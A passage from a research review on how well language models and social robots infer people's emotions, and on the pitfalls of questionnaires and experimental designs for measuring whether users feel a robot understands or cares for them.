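which gives an *r* of about .57. Alpha also fell when they left out any one item, including strangeness, and that is possible only if comfort correlates at least about .50, on average, with the other three. So people who enjoyed the conversation more usually found it *less* strange. A model that merely copied its enjoyment rating into the comfort column ought to have got a positive correlation.

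A scoring error would explain the result more simply. The page for the public data file, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES) Dataset* (2024), gives the wording of the strangeness item but not whether the stored scores are already reversed. Someone could easily reverse them a second time, or mistake raw scores for reversed ones. Either way, the column labelled "comfort" would contain strangeness scores. With the error corrected, the models' correlations for comfort would be .44 to .67, similar to those for the other items. The seven people who seemed to enjoy a strange conversation would have enjoyed a comfortable one, and the models would have been right about all of them. VADER's correlation for comfort was also negative (−.27, not significant), and confusing curiosity with ease is an unlikely explanation for a method based on a word list.

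Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on a single reversed item, but they cite a control experiment in support. The models rated conversations that GPT-4o had written to be happy, neutral, frustrated or hostile. Their ratings matched the mood perfectly on four items and ran perfectly in reverse on strangeness (a rank correlation of −1.0). Happier conversations should get lower strangeness ratings, so the result is a failure only if those scores had already been converted to comfort. In that case, the models rated hostile conversations as the most comfortable, which contradicts the idea that they mistake engagement for comfort. It also contradicts the live test, where the robot's strangeness rating rose when someone refused to go on talking.

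For now, the inversion is more likely to be a scoring error than a fact about language models, though none of this proves it. Anyone with the data file could check by correlating the strangeness column with the fun column and then rerunning the analysis. A positive correlation would mean that the stored scores are already reversed.

The models probably do overrate comfort, even if the scores were reversed. People's average for comfort was 3.00, exactly the middle of the scale, so reversing the scores would not change it. The models' ratings averaged 0.92 higher. In the terms of the truth and bias model, the tracking of comfort is in doubt, but the directional bias appears in both the old conversations and the live ones.

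### Human judges of the same conversations

Irfan and colleagues had three researchers, all native Swedish speakers, watch videos of the 25 conversations and score each for overall enjoyment. These scores correlated .39 with people's own ratings of satisfaction, .26 with fun, .09 with interest and .42 with comfort, but only the correlation with comfort was statistically significant. Models that read a machine translation of the conversations seem to have come closer to people's own ratings of fun and interest than the researchers did, even though the researchers could see and hear the speakers. Pereira, Marcinek and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar advantage for language models on the same recordings in *Multimodal User Enjoyment Detection in Human-Robot Conversation*.

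The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts. They gave one overall score, on a scale whose lowest level is discomfort or frustration, while Lockwood's models answered the same four questions as the participants. The experts' correlations are also based on ranks, unlike the models'.

The participants' ratings may sometimes be inaccurate. One participant told the robot about having seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they thought so. The participant asked twice to change the subject, fidgeted and looked round at the experimenters, but then rated the conversation highly on every measure. Irfan and colleagues suspect that politeness or the novelty of talking to a robot raised the ratings. Another participant laughed off the robot's many failures so cheerfully that the experts scored the conversation well, but the participant gave it low ratings.

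Lockwood's models also rated the overall quality of each conversation, and these ratings correlated negatively with the experts' average (−.21 to −.33), though there were too few conversations to distinguish these correlations from zero. The result is still surprising because Pereira and colleagues found language models about as good as human annotators at detecting enjoyment in the same material. The prompts may explain the difference, since Pereira and colleagues gave their models the experts' scale and instructions, along with worked examples of their reasoning.

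### Easier tests

Robots can more easily learn to agree with outside observers than with the person they are reading, partly because robots and observers work from the same evidence and a robot's maker can teach it the observers' conventions. Nobody can teach it to recognize what a person felt but didn't show.

Irfan's three experts agreed with one another moderately well on overall enjoyment, with a reliability of .48 for a single expert and .73 for the average of all three. But their scores correlated only .36 with the average of the participants' own four ratings. Outsiders' ratings also differ from people's own ratings of whether they felt understood. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared support seekers' ratings on six such questions with those of outsiders. The median weighted kappa was .33 for crowd workers and only .11 for trained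 experts.

Average ratings are easier still to predict. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. For words, GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated .89 to .93 with the human averages. For one set of pictures, the correlations were .89 for valence and .81 for arousal (another name for activation). These correlations are far higher than any in the Furhat study, but averaging removes the individual differences that make one person hard to read.

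If each person's ratings of pictures combine a shared part and a personal part, and any two people's ratings correlate .25, then the shared part accounts for a quarter of the variation in each person's ratings. The personal parts cancel out when several hundred people's ratings are averaged. A model that correlates .90 with that average will therefore correlate only about .90 × √.25 = .45 with a single person's ratings, unless it has information about that person in particular. For example, most people may find a photograph of a hospital ward at night slightly gloomy, while a nurse finds it homey, and a robot talking to the nurse needs information about her reaction.

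Accuracy also depends on how widely the emotions in the test material vary. A set of pictures may include both a wedding and a car crash, which are easy to rank from pleasant to unpleasant. Changes in a nurse's mood over one evening are harder to detect, because her ratings might move by only a point or two.

Tests with an answer key have a similar weakness. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025), GPT-4o scored .80 on a test of what someone in a described situation would feel, against .71 for psychology students. On photographs of eyes it averaged .83 against .67 for master's students, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only .40. Williams and Rosman's conclusion that large language models consistently outperform humans at cognitive empathy is too strong. On one of their tests, about misunderstandings, bluffs and white lies,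 the best human group consisted of eight-year-olds. None of the test questions is about a real person who could say that the answer is wrong.

### What a face reveals

A robot can use a camera to look for feelings that people leave unsaid, but psychologists have long disagreed about how much a face reveals. One tradition, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that a few basic emotions each have a characteristic expression. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that the connection is too loose for anyone to read an emotion from a face alone. Angry people often don't scowl, and people who scowl may only be concentrating. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) make the second point in the title of their paper on human-robot collaboration, *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*. Barrett's argument still allows a scowl to be useful evidence if the observer also knows the situation and how that person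 usually looks.

The Furhat recordings support that middle position. When one participant laughed, one expert scored the moment 5 for enjoyment, while the other two took the laugh for frustration and gave it 2 and 3. Another participant said with a smile and in a playful tone that they would rather not tell a robot personal things, and the experts scored that moment 5, 3 and 1. The experts found they had to learn each person's habits first and then look for changes, because crossed arms could mean different things in different people.

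Lockwood and colleagues added faces to the transcripts, but this did not improve the ratings of comfort. The faces were generated images, made to match emotions that GPT-4o-mini had inferred from the text, so they added no information about how the participants felt. It is still unknown whether real video would help a current model notice unspoken discomfort. The live Nao had real images of the two people who found it strangest, but it still missed their discomfort.

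Older studies often reported much higher accuracies for faces, and *The Role of Coherent Robot Behavior and Embodiment in Emotion Perception* (Fiorini, 2024) shows how that could happen. Participants looked at 60 pictures on a PC or on the tablet of a Pepper robot, and software classified their reactions as positive, negative or neutral with up to 97% accuracy. A classification counted as correct if it matched the picture's standard label. In the condition that produced the 97%, where Pepper gestured and spoke along with the pictures, participants' median rating for the "negative" pictures was 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 9. The software was therefore marked correct for classifying roughly neutral reactions as negative.

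The accuracy may also be partly due to how the software was tested. It classified single video frames, using only gaze direction and the position of one point on the eye. The best classifier works by finding the most similar known example, so if frames from the same seven-second clip were in both the training and the test data, it could classify a frame correctly by matching it to a neighbouring one. Another standard classifier reached only 67% on the same data.

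| Who or what made the inference | What it inferred | Signals | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models (Lockwood and colleagues) | Enjoyment | Translated transcript | Own report, 25 people | *r* = .46 to .72 |
| The same models | Comfort | Translated transcript | Own report, 25 people | *r* = −.44 to −.67, probably a scoring error; 0.92 too high on average |
| Nao with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Lockwood and colleagues) | Strangeness | Speech, plus images for three people | Own report, 4 people | 1.25 against 3.50 |
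| Three human experts (Irfan and colleagues) | Enjoyment | Video and sound | Own report, 25 people | *r* = .26 with fun, .36 with the four-item average |
| Human crowd workers and experts (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*) | Feeling understood | The conversation | Own report | Weighted kappa .33 and .11 |
| GPT-4o (Ogg and colleagues) | Five emotions | Single words | Average of many people's ratings | *r* = .89 to .93 |
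| GPT-4o (Williams and Rosman) | Six emotions | Photographs of eyes | Answer key | .83, against .67 for students |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier (Fiorini) | Positive, negative or neutral reaction | Gaze and eye position | Standard label of the picture | Up to 97% |

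## How to score whether people feel a robot cares

A researcher can find out whether the nurse feels that her robot cares by asking her. But she can also feel that it understands her and that it is pleasant company, which are separate opinions. If a questionnaire combines all three into one total, a robot can get a high score for "empathy" mostly by being pleasant company.

### What the scales ask

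The Godspeed questionnaire dates from 2009 and has five parts, which *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) lists as anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. For likeability, people rate the robot on five-point scales between five pairs of opposites, such as unfriendly and friendly. Only one pair, unkind and kind, comes close to caring, and none concerns understanding, so an entertaining robot that never listened could still score nearly full marks.

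The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) has 18 words, six of which measure warmth: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. Under the original instructions, people rate how closely they associate each word with robots in general, so researchers have to reword the instructions for a particular robot. In the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), expert reviewers passed the scale on 11 of 13 checks. It failed one because too few people had rated the initial list of words. The more serious failure was that, in the reviewers' judgment, the final words don't capture what the scale's creators defined. The creators define warmth as whether another being intends to help or harm. "Compassionate" fits that definition, but "feeling" and "emotional" are closer to measuring whether people think the robot has an inner life, which the nurse may doubt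 even if she finds it kind.

Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the scale with people who handed objects to a robot. They confirmed that the words within each of its three parts (warmth, competence and discomfort) measure a single thing, but this doesn't show whether the warmth words measure perceived good intentions.

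Two scales are designed to measure a machine's perceived empathy directly. The Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE) has 18 items, including some fillers, with separate subscales for empathic understanding and empathic response. This split is useful because the kind robot and the flat robot from the nurse's living room could each score higher on one subscale. RoPE's weakness is validation. Its creators drew up the items in an exploratory workshop, and after reviewing the existing scales, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues concluded in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (2024) that the field still had no reliable and validated instrument.

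Researchers built PETS to fill the gap. They interviewed 18 experts, turned the interviews into 100 statements, and cut the list to ten with the help of other experts and 324 people who rated imaginary systems. People rate each statement on a slider from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Six form the Emotional Responsiveness subscale, with items such as "The system sympathized with me" and "The system expressed emotions". The other four form the Understanding and Trust subscale.

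The understanding items in PETS cover the person's goals, needs and intentions, but not their feelings. If the nurse wanted company after her shift, and the kind robot kept her company while wrongly believing she was sad, she could truthfully say that it understood her needs. The longer list included "The system considered my emotions", "The system cared about me" and "The system showed kindness toward me", but all three dropped out during the statistical analysis. The final scale has no negatively worded items, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will give any system a high score.

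The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire that clients fill in about their therapist, comes closest to asking about feelings. It covers empathic understanding, regard (how much the therapist seems to value the client), unconditionality (whether that regard stays the same whatever the client says) and congruence (whether the therapist seems genuine). In the 12-item version that *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* adapted for its interview coach, four items are about understanding, including "The robot usually recognizes what I am feeling". People answer on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, so they can't give a neutral answer.

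Researchers who study couples and friends often use a different idea, *perceived partner responsiveness*, which the psychologist Harry Reis and colleagues developed. It is a person's belief that a partner understands, values and cares about them. It combines these beliefs because the theory holds that people feel close to someone when they believe all three. A combined score is therefore sensible for studying closeness between people, but a poor choice for finding out whether a robot's better guesses made any difference.

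| Scale | "It understands me" | "It cares about me" | "It is pleasant" | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed likeability | None | Kind | Liked, friendly, pleasant, nice | None |
| RoSAS warmth | None | Compassionate | Happy, social | Feeling, emotional, organic |
| RoPE | Empathic understanding | Empathic response | None | Fillers |
| PETS | Goals, needs, intentions, mental state | Sympathy, interest, support | None | Trust, expressing emotions, seeming emotionally intelligent |
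| Barrett-Lennard, 12 items | Four items | Liking, valuing, interest, warmth and care | None | Genuineness, unconditional regard |
| Perceived partner responsiveness | Understanding | Valuing, caring | None | None |

Some items could go in more than one column. "The system considered my mental state" might mean that the system worked out how the person felt, or that it was considerate about it. But the table shows why two studies of "perceived warmth" may disagree without either being wrong. To separate understanding from care, a researcher could use the Barrett-Lennard items and report the two groups of four separately. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* averages all 12 items into one score, 1.56 for a supportive coach and −0.94 for a businesslike one, so readers can't tell whether the students felt better understood or only better liked.

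### The halo effect

People may not rate qualities independently even when each has its own subscale. The *halo effect* is a general good impression that raises every rating, even for unrelated qualities. If the nurse likes the robot's voice, she may also rate the robot higher for understanding her.

Psychotherapy clients' ratings of empathy tend to overlap with their ratings of a therapist's other qualities. Alan Gurman's 1977 review covered more than 20 studies, most of which used the Barrett-Lennard inventory. Elliott and colleagues report that clients' ratings of empathy correlated on average .62 with their ratings of congruence, .53 with positive regard and .28 with unconditionality. When researchers analysed the scale scores together, they typically found a single global factor that included empathy, congruence and regard. Analyses of the individual items sometimes found that empathy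 was a separate factor.

These correlations don't prove that clients failed to tell these qualities apart, because therapists who understand their clients may really be more genuine and caring. The low figure for unconditionality also suggests that clients weren't just giving every item the same rating. Elliott and colleagues take a middle view, in which empathy is a distinct part of a broader quality of the relationship.

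The two halves of PETS overlap even more. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, compared 200 people who answered in English with 200 who answered in Chinese. Emotional Responsiveness correlated .85 with Understanding and Trust in the English sample and .94 in the Chinese one. These figures come from a model that corrects for measurement error, while Gurman's are presumably uncorrected. Judging by the subscales' reliabilities, the uncorrected correlations would be about .78 and .84, still well above .62.

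Schmidmaier and Zheng's team also tested whether one factor fit the data as well as two. It fit significantly worse in both languages, but merging the factors lowered the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, by .058 in English and only .009 in Chinese. The team suggests treating the subscales as closely related aspects of one impression, at least in Chinese.

The study's design may explain part of the overlap. Each participant watched one of four videos, two showing an empathic companion and two showing a plain task application. Suppose the two subscales were uncorrelated among people who watched the same kind of video, but the companions scored two standard deviations higher on both. Pooling everyone would still produce a correlation of .50. Calculating the correlation separately for each video would be better, and anyone can do this for the English data, which are public.

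A more basic problem is that the original PETS scenarios didn't separate warmth from accuracy. The empathic systems acknowledged how the user felt, expressed emotion themselves and offered support, while the systems they were compared with did little of this. No scenario had a warm system that misread the user's feelings or a cold one that read them correctly. The scale could distinguish a companion from an office application, but that is little evidence that it could distinguish the nurse's two robots.

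*Watching AI Think* (2026) compared a text chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" with a version that displayed none. The total PETS score was 55.61 with the supportive thinking and 45.81 without it. Emotional Responsiveness rose by about 14 points, from 35.21 to 49.10, which implies that Understanding and Trust rose by only about four to six, depending on how much each half counts toward the total. People apparently didn't raise every slider by the same amount.

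The direct way to test a scale is to vary the robot's manner and its accuracy independently and see which one moves the understanding items. Suppose people rate "The robot understood how I felt" from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Kind manner | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Flat manner | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Manner is worth 2.5 points here and the right label only 0.5. Whatever its wording, this item mostly measures manner. (The robot has to name the feeling aloud in every version, or people can't tell whether it was wrong.)

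An easier check is to add a question about something the robot's manner can't affect, such as the quality of its camera. If people rate the kind version's camera higher, the difference gives a rough idea of how much halo to expect in the other ratings. The interview coach study happened to include a similar test. On a short form of RoSAS, eight students gave the supportive coach 6.06 out of 7 for warmth and the businesslike one 2.06, while competence ratings didn't differ significantly. A strong halo should have raised competence too, but eight people are too few to rule out a moderate one.

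### Warmth without the exact emotion

Reachy Mini is a small desktop robot with a movable head and two antennae, but it can't make facial expressions. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) showed 100 people online ten clips of the robot, each about ten seconds long and meant to express a different emotion through movement and sound. Viewers chose the emotion they thought the robot was portraying and rated the robot on several traits. Because the viewers were reading the robot's emotions, the study doesn't measure the robot's empathic accuracy, but it does show what people can base a feeling of warmth on.

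Viewers picked the intended emotion only 30.5% of the time. They did well with anger (81.8%) and sadness (55.0%), but almost nobody recognised love (1.0%) and nobody recognised disgust. Their warmth ratings still varied widely between clips, from 2.29 out of 7 for anger to 5.20 for amusement.

Rogel and colleagues conclude that the expressions shaped perceived warmth even when viewers misidentified the emotion. They don't report warmth separately for viewers who were right and viewers who were wrong, which would be the obvious way to show this, but their published averages support the claim for amusement. The amused robot's average warmth rating was 5.20, and about 43 of the 100 viewers identified the emotion correctly. Even if all 43 gave the highest possible rating of 7, the rest must have averaged at least 3.8. So viewers who misidentified amusement still rated the robot much warmer, on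 average, than viewers rated the angry robot.

Still, every viewer who named an emotion for the amusement clip chose a positive one. Across all the clips, the more positive a viewer found the expression, the warmer they rated the robot (a correlation of .57). A general sense that the robot was in a good mood seems to have been enough to make it seem warm, and the exact emotion mattered less.

The choice of words could also change the result. Rogel and colleagues say that RoSAS informed their questions, but they used "warm", "likeable", "trustworthy" and "friendly", none of which is among the RoSAS warmth words. An angry robot is plainly not friendly, but it may well seem "emotional" and "feeling", which both count towards warmth on RoSAS.

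The other dissociation concerns text, not robots. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from three language models with replies from people with a background in psychology, all written to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' replies averages between 4.14 and 4.20, a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

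The researchers then marked every phrase in the replies that used one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person had said, validating a feeling or giving advice. The models usually began by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes with a short expression of sympathy first, and then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. This template fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second set of posts, with newer models and ordinary Reddit users, it fitted 60 to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones.

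Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people like the models' replies. That is plausible, but a comparison of averages can't establish it, because the models' replies may also have been better in other ways. Using a template also doesn't mean the models understood nothing. Paraphrasing a post requires some grasp of what it says, and at least 97% of the replies from each model in the first set contained a paraphrase. The study does show that a reply can follow a formula and still be rated more empathic than one a trained person wrote from scratch, so finding the right words is probably the easiest part of making a robot with a language model seem to care.

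### Who should do the rating

The raters in that study hadn't written the posts, so their scores measure expressed empathy. The same is true of the 193 people in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), who scored replies with a single question, from 1 ("not empathic") to 5 ("very empathic"). Outside raters cost little, and each can judge many replies to the same post with no sign of which ones a machine wrote. That control is impossible when the nurse is talking to a robot about her own night.

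Each rater in Lee and colleagues' first study saw six replies to a post, including one that the researchers had told a model to write with very little empathy. One such reply said of a heartbroken colleague that "she'll get over it". After reading that, people may rate an average reply as kinder than they otherwise would. A single research assistant also wrote all the human replies, so the study compared language models with one person, not with people in general.

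Observers' ratings are a poor substitute for the user's own when measuring whether the user felt cared for. Elliott and colleagues note that observers' ratings of taped therapy sessions agree only moderately with clients' own ratings. The PETS validation has the same weakness, because participants rated whether the system "sympathized with me" after only watching a video of someone else's companion, so they were reporting how they imagined they would feel.

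A language model can also act as an onlooker. Gueorguieva and colleagues used one to label the tactics in nearly 4,000 replies, after people had labelled the smaller set by hand. This is sensible because anyone can check the text for a tactic such as a paraphrase. Using a model's score in place of the nurse's own answer about whether she felt understood is much harder to justify. A model may also give higher scores to replies structured like its own, so developers should compare its scores with users' ratings before using it as a judge.

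### Watching what people do

Questionnaires interrupt the interaction, and some people answer them more carefully than others, so researchers also study behaviour. They most often measure self-disclosure, which is how much personal information someone reveals and how intimate it is. A person who tells a robot about a frightening mistake at work presumably trusts it to some extent.

But Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confide in a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. The nurse might tell the flat robot about the wrong dose because it doesn't seem to care. The amount she says can mislead too. If a robot misreads her, she might say "No, I'm not sad, I'm just tired, it was a long night", which is longer than the "yes" she would give if it were right. A robot that talks a lot also leaves her less time to disclose anything, whatever she thinks of it. One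 student complained that they had spent more time listening to the interview coach than talking.

Disclosure is therefore most useful alongside a questionnaire. After the conversation, Tran and colleagues, who built the robot that makes listening noises, gave people PETS and two measures of closeness, and asked how much the robot seemed to pay attention. For one of the closeness measures, the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, people see pairs of circles with increasing overlap and choose the pair that best represents them and the robot. If disclosure rises but none of these ratings do, the robot has probably become easier to talk to without seeming any more caring.

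### Novelty, politeness and the AI label

Most people in robot studies have never had a conversation with a robot, and a first meeting can be exciting whatever the robot does. The simplest remedy is to hold several sessions. The interview coach study held three, a week apart, and warmth ratings stayed high. But in the second week, when the robot praised every answer before commenting on it, students began to doubt that it meant what it said. One wondered "whether it's just the program saying that". Another said the robot was perhaps "a little too encouraging".

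The warmth scale in that study had only two words, "compassionate" and "sociable", and neither is about sincerity. The Barrett-Lennard items on genuineness would better detect doubts about sincerity, if researchers report them separately. The same worry applies to the templated replies, which raters judged one or a few at a time. Someone who heard that sequence every night for a month might start to find it insincere, and no single-session study can rule this out.

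The students expressed their doubts in interviews but not in their ratings, perhaps partly out of politeness. Participants often assume that the person handing them the questionnaire built the robot, and they don't want to be unkind about it. One participant in the Furhat study, for example, fidgeted through a conversation about UFOs and then rated it highly. Participants who meet both a warm robot and a cold one can also easily guess which one the researchers hope they will prefer. It helps if participants answer alone, on their own phones, after being told that the team has no stake in the result. Because they can't favor both robots, asking which one they would like to keep may also reveal more than asking them to rate each.

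People also differ in how they use a scale. In the 2026 PETS study, Chinese and English-speaking participants gave the empathic companions similar scores, but the Chinese participants rated the plain applications much higher than the English-speaking participants did, with a median difference of up to 52 points out of 100 on Emotional Responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues note that Chinese respondents tend to avoid the extreme negative end of scales, and that the two groups came from different recruitment companies. Either could explain part of the gap. A score of 60 therefore means little on its own, so every group of participants needs to rate a comparison robot too.

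Finally, people's ratings change when they are told they are dealing with a machine. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews in which, in nearly every comparison, people rated AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones. They add that people rate a reply as less empathic when told that an AI wrote it, whether or not one did. Yin, Jia and Wakslak similarly found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, but that labelling a message as AI-written reduced this effect.

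A text study can hide the fact that an AI wrote the replies, but people can see that a robot is a machine. The advantage that language models have in blind comparisons may therefore shrink or disappear when a robot speaks the same words, and a company shouldn't quote the blind result as evidence about its robot. This is less of a problem when a study compares two robots, since people know that both are machines. Even then, the researcher has to introduce them in the same way. If the nurse hears that one of them "uses AI to read your emotions" and hears nothing about the other, she may rate the description instead of the robot.

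## Experiments that vary accuracy and warmth separately

Most experiments on robot empathy compare an "empathic" robot with a "neutral" one. The empathic robot usually reads the user's state and responds kindly to it, while the neutral robot does neither. If people rate the neutral robot 3 out of 7 and the empathic one 6, researchers can't tell how much of the three-point difference comes from reading the user's state and how much comes from responding kindly.

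Bickmore and Schulman (2007), in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, ran into this problem with Louise, a life-sized on-screen character. They upset 16 people with rigged arithmetic tests, and then Louise asked how they felt. In one version people chose from six answers, such as "stressed" or "exhausted", so Louise always had the right label and gave a fitting reply with a look of concern. In the other version people answered freely, and Louise always replied "Really? That is interesting to hear" with a neutral face. Everyone met both versions. Among the 15 people analysed, positive mood ended up 2.47 points below its starting level after the sympathetic version and 4.87 points below after the other. Satisfaction with Louise was 3.20 against 2.60 out of 7. (The paper gives this second difference as significant, but its test statistic, 2.07 with 14 degrees of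 freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about .06.)

Bickmore and Schulman concluded that empathic accuracy matters more than letting people express themselves freely, but their study did not test accuracy separately from warmth. It compared a concerned reply with an indifferent one and also changed how people could answer. The second version of Louise never misread anyone because it made no guess about their feelings. Testing accuracy alone would have required a Louise that looked just as concerned but sympathised about the wrong thing.

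A 2013 chess study by Iolanda Leite and colleagues has a similar weakness. An iCat, a robot with a cartoonish, movable face, watched two people play chess and reacted to the moves with empathy for one player and neutrally towards the other. Among the 31 participants, the favoured players found the robot friendlier. Both players saw the same robot during the same game, which neatly kept its appearance and voice constant. But the robot both read the favoured player's feelings and treated that player kindly, while the other player had to watch it side with an opponent. Some of the difference in ratings may come from feeling left out.

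### Crossing the two factors

A researcher can separate the two with the same four combinations of manner and accuracy that test a questionnaire. For the tired nurse, the versions in this 2 by 2 design might be:

| | Correct reading | Incorrect reading |
|---|---|---|
| Warm delivery | Turns to her and says softly, "You seem tired. I'll keep you company." | Turns to her and says softly, "You seem sad. I'll keep you company." |
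| Plain delivery | Faces the wall and says flatly, "You seem tired." | Faces the wall and says flatly, "You seem sad." |

This design lets researchers measure the separate effects of accuracy and warmth, and test whether the effect of one depends on the other. People may forgive a warm robot for a mistake that would annoy them in a less warm one, or they may mind the mistake more when it comes with misplaced sympathy.

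The incorrect reading has to be about as unpleasant as the correct one. If the robot always mistook bad moods for good ones, the inaccurate robot would also be the more cheerful one. The researcher also needs to know the true state before the robot speaks, for example by having the nurse record it privately on a phone. A third column in the design, in which the robot offers no reading, would show whether a wrong guess is worse than none.

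Scripted mistakes may be cruder than the ones a real system makes. A *yoked control* avoids this by using the system's real output. The robot generates responses for one participant, and a second participant receives the same responses. The sentences are therefore equally kind and equally long for both participants, and each emotion comes up as often for one as for the other, but the responses differ in how well they fit the listener.

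It is better to borrow only the emotion label. If the robot repeated a remark about the nurse's patients to her retired neighbour, he would conclude that it wasn't listening, which is a much bigger failure than misreading his mood. The robot should use the nurse's label but write its own sentence from what the neighbour said, and should time its nods and pauses to him. Borrowed labels will sometimes be right. If 70% of people are tired after a night shift, 20% are calm and 10% are sad, a label borrowed from another night worker is correct 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Because the yoked group still receives some correct labels, a small difference between the groups doesn't prove that accuracy is unimportant.

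*The Impact of Robots' Facial Emotional Expressions on Light Physical Exercises* (2023) used a simpler control. People exercised by pushing against the arm of Sawyer, a robot with a face on a screen. In one version the face went from neutral to happy to surprised as they completed sets of pushes, and in the other it stayed happy throughout. The second robot was pleasant without responding to anyone, but its face was also less varied. Replaying one person's sequence of faces to another would have removed that difference. (Even the responsive face reacted only to pushes, so it needed no inference about feelings.)

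### The cheerful robot in a bad situation

An early experiment did vary accuracy on purpose. Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, showed 133 people videos of a robot with a person. Each viewer was in one of six groups:

| | Things are going well | Things are going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Responds as if things are going well | Responds as if things are going badly |
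| Neutral | Neutral response | Neutral response |
| Inaccurate | Responds as if things are going badly | Responds as if things are going well |

Viewers trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the person's feelings. But in the bad situation, they rated its empathic abilities higher when it responded as if things were going well.

The questionnaire explains part of this. Cramer's doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), lists the four statements that measured perceived empathic ability: the robot was patient with the person, tried to keep them from worrying, cared for them and showed interest in them. None of the four is about understanding. Viewers judged separately whether what the robot said matched the person's feelings, so they could notice that it had misunderstood the situation and still give it a high score for empathic ability.

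The cheerful robot has an advantage on the statement about worrying almost by definition, since telling someone that all is well is an attempt to stop them worrying. But it probably also scored higher on at least one of the other three statements. With about 22 viewers per group, a difference between two groups has to be around 0.6 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on this 7-point scale, to be statistically significant. If only the statement about worrying differed, its score would have to be more than three points higher to raise the four-statement average by 0.8.

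A more general preference for cheerfulness, like the one Rogel and colleagues found with Reachy Mini, would explain that. Cramer and colleagues' design can't rule this out in the bad situation, where the inaccurate robot was always the cheerful one. In the good situation the inaccurate robot was the gloomy one, so averaging over both situations removes the problem by making the accurate and inaccurate robots cheerful equally often. The finding about trust is therefore the sounder of the two, as long as it held in both situations.

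Viewers also may not have thought the robot had made a mistake. Someone who tells a struggling friend "You're doing great" may know how badly things are going and be trying to help. Cramer and colleagues varied the robot's response, so viewers could only guess what the robot had inferred. A follow-up could have the robot say how it thinks the person is doing before it cheers them up. If viewers rated "I can see this is going badly, but you'll manage" much higher than "You must be pleased with how this is going", they would be rewarding encouragement and not just cheerfulness.

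The drop in trust is also open to interpretation, because the thesis lists two trust scales for the experiment. One measures whether the robot seemed capable and reliable. A lower score on it would mean that misreading someone makes a robot seem less competent, but possibly no less warm. The other has 14 pairs of opposites, including "competent/incompetent" and "warm/cold", so a lower score could mean that the robot seemed less competent or less warm.

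Finally, the viewers were only onlookers to someone else's bad day, and the person in the video might have found the cheerfulness infuriating.

### An apology fitted to the user's mood

Hong and colleagues tested people who were interacting with a robot themselves. They first checked how well Google's Gemini models describe emotions in 36 videos of a robot handing things to people at a craft table. Sixty online workers described the emotions they saw in their own words. Hong and colleagues turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored .860 and Gemini 2.5 Pro .852. An older type of system, which labels the face and lists nearby objects, scored .771.

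In the second study, 40 people assembled bags of sweets from materials brought by a Temi wheeled service robot. After one faultless run, the robot twice stopped too far away, and apologised each time it tried again. One apology was always "Apologies for the delay; here are your items." For the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the person's emotions from a clip of their reaction and rewrote the apology to suit. After each delivery, people wrote down what they were feeling. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and these reports was .693.

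Hong and colleagues call this moderate alignment and suggest that the model captures what an observer sees better than what a person feels. That fits other evidence about observers, but the score is hard to interpret. In the first study, they had Gemini list only the objects in the scene, and this list scored .789 against the observers' descriptions of emotions. A single emotion word from Gemini scored only slightly higher, at .808. A similarity of .693 therefore doesn't mean the model was 69% right, and it may not mean the model was right about anything specific to the person.

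Comparing Gemini's descriptions with other participants' reports, as a shuffled baseline, would settle this. If the descriptions matched those reports as well as they matched the participant's own, they would contain no information about how one person's feelings differed from another's. Hong and colleagues have released their data and code, which may be enough for someone else to run the check.

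Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology, but the group's ratings hardly differed between the two. On a 5-point scale, the failure with the adapted apology lowered trust by somewhere between 0.01 and 0.62 points compared with the faultless delivery. With the fixed apology, the change was somewhere between a gain of 0.01 and a loss of 0.61. The robot did not seem clearly more likeable, intelligent or lifelike with one apology than with the other.

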